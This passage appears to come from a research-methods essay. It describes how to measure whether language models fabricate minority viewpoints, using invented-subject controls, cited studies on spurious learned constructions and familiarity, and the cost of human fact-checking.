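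Suppose the fixed-number prompt yields four untraceable positions per question on real subjects. If it also yields about four per question on invented subjects, the untraceable positions on real subjects are probably inventions too. If the model usually declines to answer questions about invented subjects, more of the untraceable positions on real subjects may be real. The comparison isn't exact, since a model may reject an invented epidemic more readily than an obscure position on a real one.

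*LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (Dunn and Eida, 2025) shows what can happen without such controls. Linguists test whether models have learned particular grammatical constructions, meaning patterns that speakers recognize as distinct. Dunn and Eida found that models also distinguish constructions that human speakers do not recognize. When they simulated a linguist who wrongly believed that these constructions existed, the standard tests overwhelmingly supported the false belief. A researcher who asks only about real minority views could similarly mistake fluency for knowledge, because the model might answer just as fluently about views that nobody holds.

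The controls have to be new to the model. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes fictional things that a model has probably read about, such as characters in novels, from those that researchers constructed to be unfamiliar. Sherlock Holmes would be a poor control because the model can recall real text about him. Researchers should search large text collections for each invented name before using it, as was done for PhantomBench.

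The main results would be the numbers of real views, fabrications and confident fabrications that each elicitation prompt adds per question. Items in the same reply are not independent, so researchers should calculate margins of error from the variation between questions, not between items. If a prompt added eight items per question, 100 questions would produce 800 items to check. At 15 minutes per item, checking them would take 200 hours for one elicitation prompt and one model, which is probably the main reason so few studies measure both recovery and fabrication.
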